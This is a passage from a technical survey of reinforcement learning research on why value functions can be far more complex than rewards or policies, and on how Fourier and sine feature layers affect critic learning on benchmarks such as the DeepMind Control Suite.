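In both cases the best action leads to 0.4375, or 0.0111 in binary, which means no reward at the next step and then a reward at each of the following three. Taking action 1 from 0.71875 would lead to 0.5, or 0.1000, which means a reward at the next step and then none for three steps. A network that chooses the same action in both states will therefore choose the wrong one in one of them.

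With $\gamma = 0.99$, the horizon is 100 and the policy has about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ pieces. An agent would have to observe its state to about 30 decimal places, while standard double-precision arithmetic provides about 16. The policy still has a very short description because it depends on only one digit of the state. As with parity, it is simple by description length but complex by frequency. The exact value function is a fractal, with no slope at any point.

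### How well a simple policy can do

Dong and colleagues prove that no simple policy scores nearly as well as the complicated best policy in this problem. Any policy that earns at least 92 percent of the best expected total must have a number of pieces that grows exponentially with $H$, at least in proportion to $e^{cH}/H$ for some constant $c$.

The proof assumes $H > 500$. A policy with far fewer than $2^H$ pieces takes a single action throughout most intervals of length $2^{-H}$, although half the states in each interval need the other action. A wrong choice loses at least 0.366, because it forfeits a reward $H$ steps away and $\gamma^H$ is close to $1/e$. The average loss over such an interval is therefore at least 0.183. The proof counts this loss in only half of the intervals, which gives about 0.089 per step. The agent can't avoid these intervals, because doubling keeps spreading it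 almost evenly over the whole line. The best policy earns at most 1 per step, so the shortfall is more than 8 percent.

A crude policy that always takes action 0 nevertheless does quite well. The agent is in the upper half about half the time. The best policy can't do better than that during the first $H$ steps, because the starting digits have already fixed those rewards. For long horizons, the crude policy earns about 73 percent of the best total. Whether a network can realize this reward function therefore depends on how close to the best score it has to come.

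The theorem also concerns networks with a fixed number of layers. On a line, a two-layer ReLU network with $d$ hidden units has at most $d+1$ linear pieces, but one with $H$ such layers can have up to $(d+1)^H$, because each layer can fold the line again. Dong and colleagues tried building the repeated Bellman update into a deep network, which can then represent the Q-function, but they found it hard to train even on a small problem.

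Unlimited width doesn't solve the problem either. In another theorem from the same paper, the agent learns the exact Q-values at every state it visits and fits them with an infinitely wide two-layer network, choosing the fit with the smallest weights. It still needs exponentially many samples to earn more than 99 percent of the best possible total reward. The smallest-weight fit to $n$ samples uses at most $32n+1$ hidden units, so a small dataset always produces a function with few pieces. The learner has enough capacity but fails because it prefers this kind of simple function. A learner that preferred short descriptions might have found the rule about digit $H+1$ from far fewer examples.

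### Random problems and planning

Dong and colleagues then checked whether such complexity also arises without a deliberate construction. They generated 1,000 problems with two actions, ten steps per episode and a reward equal to the state. For each action, a random function with three linear pieces mapped the current state to the next. In 8.6 percent of these problems, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. They also generated semi-random problems, in which this mapping alternated between high and low values at evenly spaced points. In 68.7 percent of these, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces.

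DQN was trained on a semi-random problem whose best policy has 765 pieces and whose Q-function has about 40,000. The network had one hidden layer with up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) units. Larger networks did better, but even the largest did not come close to the best score after a million episodes. SLBO and MBPO, which learn a model of the environment and train a network on it, also failed.

Dong and colleagues attribute these failures to a lack of capacity, but this explanation is doubtful for DQN. A network with 16,384 hidden units can't reproduce 40,000 pieces, but it only has to rank two actions correctly. A zigzag that crosses zero wherever the best action changes would rank them correctly with only about 765 pieces. The largest network could represent such a function, so training may have failed to find it.

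A short search at decision time did much better. The planner tries every sequence of $k$ actions in a learned model of the environment, adds up the predicted rewards, and uses the Q-network only to estimate the rewards after that. With $k=3$ and a Q-network of just 64 hidden units, it came close to the best score. The model learned from data the agent had collected while training its Q-network, so missing experience does not explain why DQN failed.

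Planning helps in the doubling problem because each planned step shifts the digits one place, which brings the digit that matters closer to the front. With $k$ planned steps and a horizon of $H$, a Q-function with $2^{H-k+1}$ pieces is enough for the best possible score. For $H=4$ and $k=3$, that is 4 pieces instead of the policy's 32. Planning always reduces the number of pieces by a factor of about $2^k$, so three steps would make little difference with a horizon of 100.

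Dong and colleagues also tested planning on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Planning four steps ahead clearly improved a humanoid's score, but planning helped little with simpler bodies. Planning 16 steps ahead did not work well for the humanoid, and they suspect that errors in the learned model accumulated.

### Comparing models, policies and value functions

Counting linear pieces only works for functions made of them. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) uses a more general measure, the size and depth of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes the function. In its first example, the state is a row of $n$ bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent receives a reward only when all the bits are 0. A small, shallow circuit can compute both the reward and the effect of each action. But flipping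 two bits never changes the parity of the state, which is whether its number of ones is odd or even, so the agent can never reach the reward from the half of the states with an odd number of ones. A circuit that computes the value function therefore has to compute parity, which a circuit of fixed depth can do only if its size grows faster than any power of $n$.

The best policy in this problem is still simple. It flips any two ones. If the number of ones is odd, every action is equally useless, so the policy doesn't need to compute parity. A value network could even be wrong about all the odd states and still lead to good actions, for instance if it gave lower values to states with more ones.

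Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that the gap found by Zhu and colleagues is too small to matter for neural networks. The broader family of problems in Zhu and colleagues' paper relies on the majority function, which outputs 1 if most of the bits are 1, and a network with a few layers can compute it. Such a network can also compute parity by adding up the bits and applying a zigzag function to the total. Feng and Zhong therefore constructed problems with larger gaps.

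In one of these problems, the state contains a logical formula. The agent sets the formula's variables one at a time and receives a reward of 1 if the formula is true at the end. It can also give up at the first step and receive 0.5. The rules are simple, but choosing the first action correctly requires knowing whether any setting of the variables makes the formula true. This is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete, so the optimal policy and the value function are both hard to compute. A network that can't distinguish satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones will tend to treat them alike. If its attempts succeed less than half the time, it gets the most reward by always giving up, even on formulas that a better agent could satisfy.

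In the other problem, the state contains a logic circuit, and the agent chooses which gate to evaluate next. It receives a reward once the final gate outputs 1. Evaluating each gate after its inputs is optimal whatever the final output is, so a simple policy is enough. But computing the value of the initial state requires predicting that output before the agent has evaluated any gates. This prediction is P-complete, so an ordinary computer can make it step by step in reasonable time, but there is probably no way to make it in a few parallel steps. Feng and Zhong prove that a network can't represent this value function if its number of layers is fixed and its width grows only polynomially with the circuit's size. Their proof relies on the widely held assumption that fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuits can't solve every problem in P, even with majority gates.

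Feng and Zhong conclude that an environment's rules tend to be easiest to represent, followed by the best policy and then the best value function. When they trained networks to imitate these functions on four MuJoCo robots, using datasets of 30,000 to 300,000 examples, the relative error was largest for the Q-function, smaller for the policy and smallest for the rules. Zhu and colleagues had already found larger errors for the Q-function than for the rules on five MuJoCo robots.

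The robot experiments are weaker evidence than the theorems. Nobody knows the exact Q-function of a MuJoCo robot, so Zhu and colleagues used one that an agent had learned, which includes any errors from the agent's training. An error that remains after limited training can also reflect slow learning rather than a lack of capacity.

The value function can also be simpler than the policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes a family of imitation problems in which two safe actions have equal value and an expert chooses between them by a complicated rule. The expert's Q-function is simple because it doesn't depend on which safe action the expert chooses, but any set of policies that includes all such experts is enormous. Much of the difficulty arises because the expert can't observe the underlying state directly. If it could, its policy would be very simple.

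This makes the expert hard to copy, but an agent could match its score without copying it, by learning the simple Q-function and breaking ties in some fixed way. Dong and colleagues note that, with two actions, the policy derived from a Q-function has at most twice as many pieces as the Q-function. Measured by number of pieces, then, there is always an optimal policy that is not much more complex than the Q-function, and in problems like evaluating a circuit the policy can be far simpler.

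### Enough capacity but too few updates

None of these theorems covers how long training takes. Yang and colleagues studied this with a version of Dong and colleagues' random problems. The reward was again equal to the state, and the function for each action had ten random kinks, where its slope changed. They divided the line into 1,000 bins and recorded the result of both actions from the middle of each bin. These 2,000 transitions covered the whole line, so the agent did not need to explore.

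They first trained a four-layer ReLU network, with 400 units in each layer, by Q-learning on this fixed dataset. After 400 passes through the data, or about 4,000 updates, it significantly underfitted the exact Q-function. They then changed the set-up to find out why:

- Training directly on the exact Q-values did not remove the underfitting, so bootstrapping was not its only cause.
- A network with 12 layers also underfitted, so more depth did not help.
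- The original four-layer network fitted well after 2,000 passes.

The small network could evidently already represent the function and only needed more updates, as the kernel analysis predicts for a function with strong high-frequency components. This also fits the suspicion that DQN failed on the semi-random problem more because of its training than its capacity. A network with Fourier features, which speed up the learning of high frequencies, fitted the function after 400 passes.

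Kumar and colleagues found that bootstrapping can still add to underfitting. Five times as many updates solved the problem on the line, but extra updates on bootstrapped targets made things worse in their experiments. Agents that alternate between acting and training can also make only a limited number of updates for each new piece of data.

Yang and colleagues also found an error at the opposite end of the spectrum. When they computed the targets with a frozen copy of the network, even the predictions of the network with Fourier features differed from the true values by a large constant. The offset disappeared when they stopped using the frozen copy, which is consistent with constant errors decaying slowly under frozen targets. Such an offset need not affect the choice of action.

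### Where the high frequencies come from

Yang and colleagues changed the reward to $\sin(2\pi s)$, a single slow wave, to see how a simple reward leads to a complicated value function. They averaged the frequency content of the optimal value function over many random problems. As they lengthened the horizon, high frequencies made up more of that content. The same happened when they fixed the horizon at 200 steps and raised the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.99.

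The doubling problem shows how this happens. Suppose the agent always takes action 0 and receives Yang and colleagues' sine reward. After $h$ steps the state is $2^h s$ (without its whole part), so the value function is

$$V(s) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h \sin(2\pi\, 2^h s).$$

Each step further into the future contributes a wave with twice the frequency of the one before, and the discount factor determines how quickly these waves shrink. Measured by squared amplitude, the value function divides up as follows:

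| $\gamma$ | Share at the reward's own frequency | Share at more than 1,000 times that frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | almost 0% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 82% |

Under the $k^2$ law for ReLU networks on a circle, the wave from each further step into the future takes four times as long to learn as the one before it, so the wave from ten steps ahead takes about a million times as long as the reward.

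High frequencies appear in the value function when the dynamics stretch small differences, so that two nearly identical states soon lead to very different places. A long horizon alone does not produce them. If each step halved the state instead of doubling it, rewards further in the future would contribute lower and lower frequencies, and the value function would be smooth even with $\gamma = 0.99$.

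The function that maps each state to the next has an average steepness of about 1 in Dong and colleagues' fully random problems, about 2 in their semi-random ones and at least 3 in Yang and colleagues' problems with ten kinks. Doubling has a steepness of 2. The variation in steepness probably explains much of the difference between 8.6 and 68.7 percent, although the two figures also use different thresholds. Because the method of drawing the problems largely determines how often complicated value functions appear, these problems can't show how common such functions are elsewhere.

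### Visited and unvisited states

Mountain Car's state consists only of the car's position and velocity, so researchers can compute nearly exact values on a grid. Nobody designed the problem to have a complicated value function, but the function has sharp edges because a slightly faster car may reach the top directly while a slightly slower one has to roll back and swing again.

Yang and colleagues trained four networks on Mountain Car for 2,000 passes: a four-layer ReLU network, an eight-layer ReLU network, a network with tanh units and a network with 16 Fourier features. To illustrate what Fourier features can do, they showed plots of the learned values beside values calculated on a grid. The comparison is only visual, so it adds less evidence than the experiments on the line.

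Their tests on the line were also limited because the training data covered every region. A network could do well by fitting each point closely, and the tests did not measure how well it estimated values in regions without data. An agent usually has to estimate values for states it has never visited.

Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, divided the Mountain Car value function into a checkerboard, trained two networks on the exact values in the light squares, and tested them on the dark ones. One network used ReLUs and the other used sine units that started at a high frequency. Both had two hidden layers of 400 units. The sine network fitted the light squares more precisely but predicted the dark squares poorly, while the ReLU network fitted the light squares more smoothly and predicted the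 dark ones well.

As in Lyle and colleagues' comparison of wide and narrow kernels, the bias that blurs real detail also produces sensible predictions where data are missing. Mavor-Parker and colleagues present the checkerboard as an illustration and did not tune the sine network for its test error, so a lower starting frequency might have reduced the difference in error. The checkerboard also has training data around each of its interior gaps. An agent that enters a completely new region has to extrapolate, which is harder for any network.

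### Simple rewards and large tasks

A simple reward function can have an extremely complex value function, and sometimes an equally complex best policy. The complexity of a reward function is therefore a poor guide to whether training can produce a policy that maximizes it. Suppose the agent in the doubling problem were rewarded for taking action 0 instead of for being in the upper half of the range. The dynamics would be the same and the reward would still take one short sentence to describe, but the best policy would be constant, and almost any network could learn it.

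A complicated reward can also have a simple optimal policy. If part of the reward depends in an intricate way on something the agent can't influence, such as the weather, that part makes the value function intricate too but doesn't change the best policy. An agent with only a policy network could ignore that part, apart from the noise it adds to training, but a value network would have to use some of its updates to fit it.

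There is much less evidence for large tasks. Dong and colleagues looked for a realistic task whose Q-function a sufficiently large network could not represent, and they did not find one. Their candidates included a humanoid with varying goals, a robot hand that turns a cube, and a robot arm that reaches, pushes and places objects. With enough samples, an ordinary agent matched the best known performance on all of them. Planning made learning faster but did not improve the final score. Dong and colleagues suggest that the size of a network's weights may be a better measure of complexity than its width, and that researchers should measure complexity during training as well as at the end.

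One possible reason is that useful control often shrinks small differences between states rather than doubling them. A robot that walks well corrects small disturbances, so similar states lead to similar futures. The value function of a good policy may then be smooth over most of the states the robot visits, with sharp edges only where it is about to fall or make contact. But matching the best known performance doesn't prove that the Q-function is simple, since the known agents could all be missing the same fine detail. Only an exact solution could rule this out, and none exists for tasks of this size.

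In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a test at a much larger scale, using language models. They trained critics to predict how likely a fixed language model was to solve a mathematics problem from a partial solution it had written. They estimated the true probabilities by letting the model finish each partial solution several times. Critics that answered in a single step had similar errors at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Critics that wrote out their reasoning before answering improved more with size.

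Shan and colleagues connect this to Feng and Zhong's theorem. A critic that answers in one step has a fixed number of layers, however wide they are, while written reasoning lets it compute for longer. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. The one-step critics' error varied sharply between training runs that differed only in random seed. A capacity limit alone would not cause this variation, so training difficulties probably contributed. Besides the extra computation, the reasoning critics had the advantage of starting their training with examples of reasoning written by a stronger model, GPT-5.

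## Benchmark experiments with Fourier features

Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of the observation, can help a value network fit high frequencies sooner when used as its inputs. A function that oscillates rapidly in the observation can vary slowly as a function of these features, so the layers above can learn it more easily. On small problems, networks with these features fitted value functions that ordinary networks blurred. The features often speed up learning on benchmark tasks too, but researchers disagree about why.

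### From a fixed basis to a sine layer

Konidaris, Osentoski and Thomas (2011), in *Value Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning Using the Fourier Basis*, used Fourier features without a neural network. They wrote the value function as a weighted sum of cosines,

$$V(x) = \sum_i w_i \cos(\pi\, c^i \cdot x),$$

where $x$ contains $d$ state variables, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each $c^i$ is a list of $d$ whole numbers from 0 to $n$. These numbers set how many half-cycles the cosine completes along each variable. Training adjusts only the weights $w_i$.

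A weighted sum of cosines like this has little bias towards low frequencies. With evenly spread data and fixed targets, the weights of high- and low-frequency cosines converge at about the same speed. Konidaris and colleagues therefore added a bias by hand, dividing each cosine's learning rate by the length of its frequency vector $c^i$ so that the agent would learn the overall shape of the value function before the details.

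Acrobot is a simulated two-link robot that has to swing itself upright, and its state has four variables. On this task, agents with 256, 1,296 or 4,096 cosine features learned better than agents with the same number of polynomial or bell-shaped features. On Mountain Car, an agent with 36 cosines started worse than the other agents because the value function has a sharp edge, and cosines tend to produce ripples around such edges, but it ended with a better policy. In a room divided by a wall, the cosines modelled the jump in value at the wall poorly, but the agent still learned a better policy than one whose features came from an exact map of the room.

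The main limitation is the size of the basis, which has $(n+1)^d$ cosines. With $n=3$, that is 256 for Acrobot but about 280 trillion for Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 24 observation variables. Konidaris and colleagues also described a version in which each cosine depends on a single variable. This version would need only 73 features for Walker, but a weighted sum of them can't represent interactions between variables.

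A neural network on top of the features removes this drawback, because its layers can combine the variables. Brellmann, Filliat and Frehse (2023), in *Fourier Features in Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks*, gave a network the features $\cos(k\pi x_j)$ for every variable $x_j$ and every $k$ from 0 to $n$. This light encoding has $d(n+1)$ features for $d$ variables, and its frequencies stay fixed while the layers above it are trained.

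Yang and colleagues let training choose the frequencies as well. They replaced the network's first layer with

$$\mathrm{LFF}(x) = \sin(Wx + c),$$

and kept ReLU layers above it. Each row of $W$ sets the direction and frequency of one wave, and $c$ shifts the waves sideways. The entries of $W$ start as random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $\pi b/d$, where $d$ is now the number of inputs to the layer and $b$ is the bandwidth. The shifts start evenly spread between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The layer needed about 40 waves per input, and performance on the hardest task fell with fewer.

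Li and Pathak (2021), in *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features*, developed a similar layer independently:

$$F_B(x) = \left[\sin(2\pi Bx),\ \cos(2\pi Bx),\ x\right].$$

The entries of $B$ are initialized with standard deviation $\sigma$, which plays the same role as the bandwidth ($\sigma = b/2d$). The main difference is that this layer also passes on the raw input $x$, so the network keeps any information that the Fourier features mix together or miss. Removing the raw input made learning much harder for Quadruped and Humanoid, but not for simpler bodies. Fixing $B$ at its random initial values hurt performance on all four tasks tested, and the harm grew with the number of inputs.

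### How the bandwidth changes the kernel

The bandwidth determines how far an update at one input spreads to others. Li and Pathak derived the neural tangent kernel for a very wide two-layer version of their network, without the raw input or the factor $2\pi$. For two inputs on a unit sphere, separated by an angle $\theta$, it is

$$K(\theta) = (1+\cos\theta)\,e^{-\sigma^2(1-\cos\theta)}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, an update on one input changes the output for an input at a right angle to it by about half as much as it changes the output for the original input. With $\sigma = 3$, the proportion is below 0.01 percent. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the kernel tends to $1+\cos\theta$, and for inputs on a circle the network can learn only a constant and single-cycle waves. Adding ReLU layers lets it learn higher frequencies too, but in numerical calculations a larger $\sigma$ still sped up the learning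 of high frequencies relative to low ones.

The best settings on benchmarks were very small. For example, Yang and colleagues used $b=0.001$ for Walker-run, where the critic has 30 inputs: 24 for the observation and 6 for the action. If each input has a size of about 1, the inputs shift the phase of a typical wave by only a ten-thousandth of a cycle. With the $\sigma$ of 0.001 that Li and Pathak used for Walker, the shift is about five thousandths of a cycle. Both Fourier layers therefore start with very low frequencies, and any high ones have to develop during training.

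This complicates the argument of Yang and colleagues that Fourier features stabilize TD learning by making updates spread less. Li and Pathak proved a similar claim, that a large enough $\sigma$ guarantees convergence if the data cover all states and actions evenly. For about 1,000 state-action pairs at least 26 degrees apart, with $\gamma = 0.99$, their formula requires a $\sigma$ of about 11. In their experiments, however, small values worked best and larger ones hurt performance. They point out that continuous tasks violate the theorem's assumptions, and that guaranteed convergence can still be slow.

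### Learning speed on control tasks

Both groups tested their layers on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies have to run, walk, hop or swing. They added the layers to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and rewards the actor for keeping its actions somewhat random. The ordinary agents had about as many parameters as the agents with sine layers.

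Yang and colleagues found that their sine layer sped up learning on the more complex tasks and made little difference on the simpler ones. They then reduced the gradient updates per step of experience. The agent with the sine layer still matched the ordinary agent when it made a quarter as many updates on Walker and a sixth as many on Quadruped-run, where this cut training time by 32 percent.

Giving the ordinary agent more updates improved its score on Walker-run but made learning collapse on Quadruped-run. If slow fitting of the value function were the ordinary agent's only problem, more updates should have helped on both tasks. Slow fitting plausibly explains the Walker result, but on Quadruped the agent also had a stability problem.

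Li and Pathak ran each task five times. Their sine layer clearly outperformed the ordinary network on six of the eight tasks and slightly outperformed it on the other two. They also compared it with other ways of discouraging overfitting, such as weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. These helped on most tasks, but weight decay hurt performance on Acrobot and Hopper. The sine layer was consistently among the best methods, and combining it with weight decay or dropout could improve results further.

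The results for agents that learn from images are less consistent. Li and Pathak applied their layer to the colour values of each pixel and reported large gains on four tasks. Yang and colleagues found that a similar layer made scores vary less between runs but did not clearly raise them. The two groups started from different image-based agents, which may explain the difference.

Both groups found that a sine layer in the critic alone gave the full benefit, while one in the actor alone gave little or none. This fits Feng and Zhong's finding that Q-functions are harder for networks to approximate than policies, but noise in the critic's targets could also explain it.

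The layer also made agents less dependent on the target network, the slowly updated copy of the critic that computes targets. Ordinary agents failed on every task without one. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, agents with the sine layer gave mixed results:

| Result without a target network | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Matched the score with one | Finger-turn, Quadruped-walk |
| Learned, but scored lower | Cheetah-run, Walker-run, Quadruped-run |
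| Failed to learn | Hopper-hop, Humanoid-run, Acrobot-swingup |

On Quadruped-run, the error in the estimated values grew very large before shrinking again, and Yang and colleagues could not explain why. Li and Pathak also saw their agent fail on Humanoid without a target network, but on Quadruped-walk it learned faster without one, probably because value spreads to earlier states sooner when the targets use the latest estimates.

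### Results with other algorithms

Li and Pathak found no consistent gain when they added their layer to PPO, which learns only from experience collected with its current policy. The best variant, with the layer in the critic alone, helped on one of four tasks and made no difference on the others. They suggest that PPO's critic matters less because observed returns already provide much of the learning signal.

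Brellmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that their fixed light encoding considerably improved PPO on all five robot tasks they tested, with ten runs per task. The encoding supplies several distinct frequencies from the start, while a sine layer starts almost flat, so the two methods may help for different reasons. The experiments also used different baseline settings, and neither group compared the two encodings directly.

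Brellmann and colleagues tested both the full set of cosines and the light encoding using DQN on four small tasks, with 30 runs each. Both encodings sped up learning on Mountain Car, Acrobot and CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, but made little difference on LunarLander, a landing task. On Mountain Car they also improved the final policy, because agents without an encoding never reached the best one. Adding higher frequencies to the light encoding raised the score up to a point and then lowered it, except on LunarLander, which showed no clear pattern.

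They also measured the average similarity between gradients from different experiences, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when updates push the network's weights in more similar directions. On Mountain Car, it fell from 0.24 for the ordinary network to 0.10 with the full set of cosines and 0.05 with the light encoding. Updates for one state therefore affected other states less, as the kernel analysis predicts for high-frequency features.

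### Fitting detail or filtering noise

The two papers that developed sine layers used the same algorithm on the same benchmark and reported similar gains, but they explain those gains in opposite ways.

Yang and colleagues think that ordinary critics underfit, as ordinary networks did on their small problems, and that the sine layer lets the critic learn real high-frequency detail sooner.

Li and Pathak think that ordinary critics overfit their TD targets, which contain errors from random transitions, from the sampling of stored experience and from the network's own estimates. They argue that a ReLU network still fits many of these errors because its learning speed falls only as $1/k^2$ with frequency $k$, and that the fitted errors then enter the next round of targets. A sine layer with a small $\sigma$ learns the smooth part of the value function and fits little of the rest.

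Each of these explanations could be right on different tasks. In a maze with lava, Li and Pathak themselves used $\sigma=3$ to fit a value function that an ordinary network had blurred. The disagreement is about which problem limits agents on standard benchmarks.

Most of the benchmark results don't show whether Fourier features help the critic learn real detail faster or use fewer updates fitting noise. Either effect would reduce the number of updates needed, and either could explain the lower errors in the estimated values that Yang and colleagues observed, mainly early in training.

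Li and Pathak tested theirs more directly by adding random noise to the targets, with standard deviations of 1, 10 and 30. This noise is large, since rewards in the suite are at most 1 per step and discounted returns are therefore at most 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Agents with the sine layer kept more of their performance than ordinary agents, which shows that the layer can filter independent noise. Bootstrapping errors are different because they come from a network and often affect neighbouring states in the same way. Some of them will have low frequencies, and Li and Pathak acknowledge that their method doesn't help when noise and signal have similar frequencies.

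They also trained networks on a grid world with 256 states, where they could calculate the correct Q-values. The ordinary network's estimates grew orders of magnitude above the true average of about 15. Networks with the sine layer either settled near the right level or grew less. The ordinary network's effective rank did not fall as its estimates diverged, and the sine network had a lower rank throughout. The rank collapse that Kumar and colleagues described therefore can't explain the divergence, at least in this problem.

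The filtering explanation depends on the waves' frequencies staying low during training. Li and Pathak say the spread of $B$ stays close to its starting value, but their measurements show a large increase. In tasks without images, it rose from 0.001 or 0.003 to about 0.1, and in image tasks it reached about 0.5. They calculate that a network with $\sigma=0.1$ should still favour low frequencies more than an ordinary network does. They suggest that the increase might be useful, because an agent with more data has less noise to filter and more detail to learn.

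### Frequencies after training

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested both layers in the same code to try to resolve the dispute. They put the layers only in the critic of a soft actor-critic agent and gave every agent the same kind of ReLU actor. They trained agents with a wide range of starting bandwidths on Walker-run, Hopper-hop and Quadruped-run.

The two layers ended up with similar frequencies, almost regardless of their starting frequencies. On Walker-run, the final bandwidth was about 2, which is 2,000 times the starting value Yang and colleagues used. Only layers with very high starting frequencies behaved differently, and agents with those layers learned badly. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute most of the increase to growth in the network's weights, which is common in deep reinforcement learning.

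They also counted how many cycles each wave completed over a batch of data. They treat a quarter of a cycle as roughly equivalent to the bend in a ReLU, and many waves completed more than that. By this crude standard, the trained features mostly have high frequencies. This contradicts the idea that sine layers help because they keep the critic smooth throughout training.

However, it doesn't show that high frequencies cause the faster learning. The advantage on Walker-run is greatest after about 100,000 steps, and we can't tell from the final frequencies which ones the critic was using at that point. Agents whose starting bandwidths were all low but differed widely also had similar early scores. A sine layer could filter noise early on and fit detail later, as Li and Pathak suggest.

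### Noisy observations

Mavor-Parker and colleagues next tested whether high frequencies make agents fragile. They trained agents normally on all eight tasks, with ten runs each, and added random noise to the observations only at test time. They chose three noise levels for each task. The medium level clearly reduced scores, but the agents still outperformed untrained ones.

At this noise level, agents with the sine layer lost their advantage and scored about the same as ordinary agents or worse. On Quadruped-run, they scored about 250 after 900,000 steps and the ordinary agents about 400, although the sine agents had been ahead when there was little noise.

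The noise never reached the sine layer in these tests, because soft actor-critic uses its critic only during training. All the actors were ReLU networks, so their extra sensitivity to noise must have come from what they learned. Training with a critic whose estimates change sharply between similar states and actions can evidently make an actor more sensitive to noise. These tests therefore have little bearing on whether sine layers filter noise in the targets, which is a different kind of noise.

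Mavor-Parker and colleagues then added medium noise to the critic's inputs and measured how its first-layer features changed. They also calculated the effective rank of the features. Averaged over the eight tasks, the published values are:

| Published measure | ReLU | ReLU with weight decay | Sine layer | Sine layer with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved under noise | 40.3 | 39.9 | 209.2 | 168.4 |
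| Effective rank | 9.6 | 2.4 | 26.6 | 19.3 |

The published results probably swap the labels of two measures, the effective rank of the features and the distance that noise moves them. As labelled, noise moves the sine features about five times as far as the ReLU features. Effective rank counts directions, so it can't be less than 1, yet the published ranks include 0.64 for Acrobot. The published distances look like averages of whole numbers, and for ReLU networks they are close to the number of inputs. For Cheetah-run, which has 23 inputs (17 observation variables and 6 actions), the published distance is exactly 23.

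Sine features are more sensitive to noise and use more independent directions whether or not the labels are swapped. If they are swapped, noise moves the sine features about 2.8 times as far as the other features, and the effective rank is 209 for the sine features and 40 for the others.

Yang and colleagues point out that a higher rank doesn't itself mean a rougher function, because a network can use many independent directions that all vary slowly. For example, the fixed Fourier features that Brellmann and colleagues tested increased the effective rank on all four DQN tasks, but on three of them the network with the full set of cosines had a lower estimated maximum slope, possibly because its input frequencies could not grow during training.

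Weight decay recovers part of the lost robustness by limiting this growth. Sine agents with weight decay matched ordinary agents without it on six of the eight tasks under medium noise, and they scored higher early in training on Humanoid-run and Quadruped-run. They still learned quickly, which suggests that their speed advantage doesn't depend on letting frequencies grow unchecked. But weight decay also helped ordinary agents, which then did at least as well under noise as sine agents with weight decay on every task.

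The choice therefore depends on whether experience is scarce and whether the agent will face noisy observations. To test the two explanations more decisively, an experiment could keep the critic's frequencies low throughout training and check whether the early advantage survives.

### Polynomials and sine units since 2025

More recent work has tried other sets of functions. Yazdannik, Tayefi and Sanisales (2025), in *Beyond ReLU*, gave DQN the Chebyshev polynomials of each state variable. These start with $T_0(x)=1$ and $T_1(x)=x$, and each later one follows from

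$$T_{n+1}(x) = 2x\,T_n(x) - T_{n-1}(x).$$

Chebyshev polynomials are closely related to Fourier features, since $T_n(\cos\theta) = \cos n\theta$. Each is a cosine on a stretched axis, with its oscillations crowded towards the ends of the range. Like the light encoding, this method treats each variable separately, so the number of features grows only linearly with the number of variables.

The best degree depended on the task. On CartPole, polynomials up to degree 4 raised the average score from 250.5 to 347.9, while those up to degree 8 lowered it to 144.0. On Mountain Car, degrees 4, 6 and 8 all scored about −112, compared with −132.3 for ordinary DQN, and solved the task in fewer than 600 episodes instead of more than 1,600. On Acrobot, only degree 8 did better than the ordinary network, scoring −85.5 compared with −86.0.

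Yazdannik and colleagues conclude that complex tasks need high frequencies, while on simple tasks high frequencies make the network fit noise in the targets. The evidence for this is weak because they trained each agent only three times, and the difference on Acrobot is smaller than the variation between runs. The CartPole results do show that too many high-frequency features can hurt, which agrees with what Brellmann and colleagues found when they raised the order of their encoding.

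Sine units have also appeared in agents for humanoid robots. *Symphony* (2025) describes an agent with a sine function between linear layers in both the actor and the critic. The sine made learning unstable, and the developers had to correct for this. One version of their unit computes

$$f(x) = s\,\sin(x/s),$$

where training sets $s$ between 0 and 1. A smaller $s$ makes the wave faster but also shallower, so its slope never exceeds 1. This stops the unit from becoming steeper as its frequency rises, although the weights around it can still grow.

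Some researchers have gone back to fixed frequencies. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) presents a soft actor-critic agent whose critic learns a representation of the state and action, then applies cosines with random, fixed frequencies to it. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) uses random cosines of the state and features from a fixed random network to estimate a policy's value from recorded data. As in the 2011 method, fitting the value function adjusts only the weights of a sum. Random sampling avoids the explosion in size because the designer chooses how many cosines to draw.

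### Robot policies and leading agents

The strongest recent results come from imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy demonstrations instead of collecting reward. In *Fourier Features Let Agents Learn High Precision Policies with Imitation Learning*, Gyenes, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on point clouds, sets of three-dimensional coordinates measured by depth cameras. The best action can change sharply with a small change in these coordinates. For example, a robot inserting a peg may have to switch from pushing to repositioning when the peg is only slightly out of line.

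In one study, researchers replaced each coordinate of the input points with sines and cosines of several fixed wavelengths. Success rates rose by up to 20 percent on a set of simulated kitchen tasks and by up to 7 percent on a second simulated benchmark. On four tasks with a real robot, the average normalized score rose from 14.8 to 40.2 percent. The researchers also randomly shifted the points by up to a few millimetres during training, to teach the network to ignore wavelengths that carried no useful information.

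Imitation doesn't involve bootstrapping, so filtering noise out of TD targets can't explain these gains. Fitting fine detail is a better explanation, although Gyenes and colleagues also saw some benefit when the scene contained little fine geometry. Their results show that a policy network can benefit from Fourier features, even though adding them to the actor gave no gain in the DeepMind Control experiments. Running and walking may not require such sharp distinctions between similar observations.

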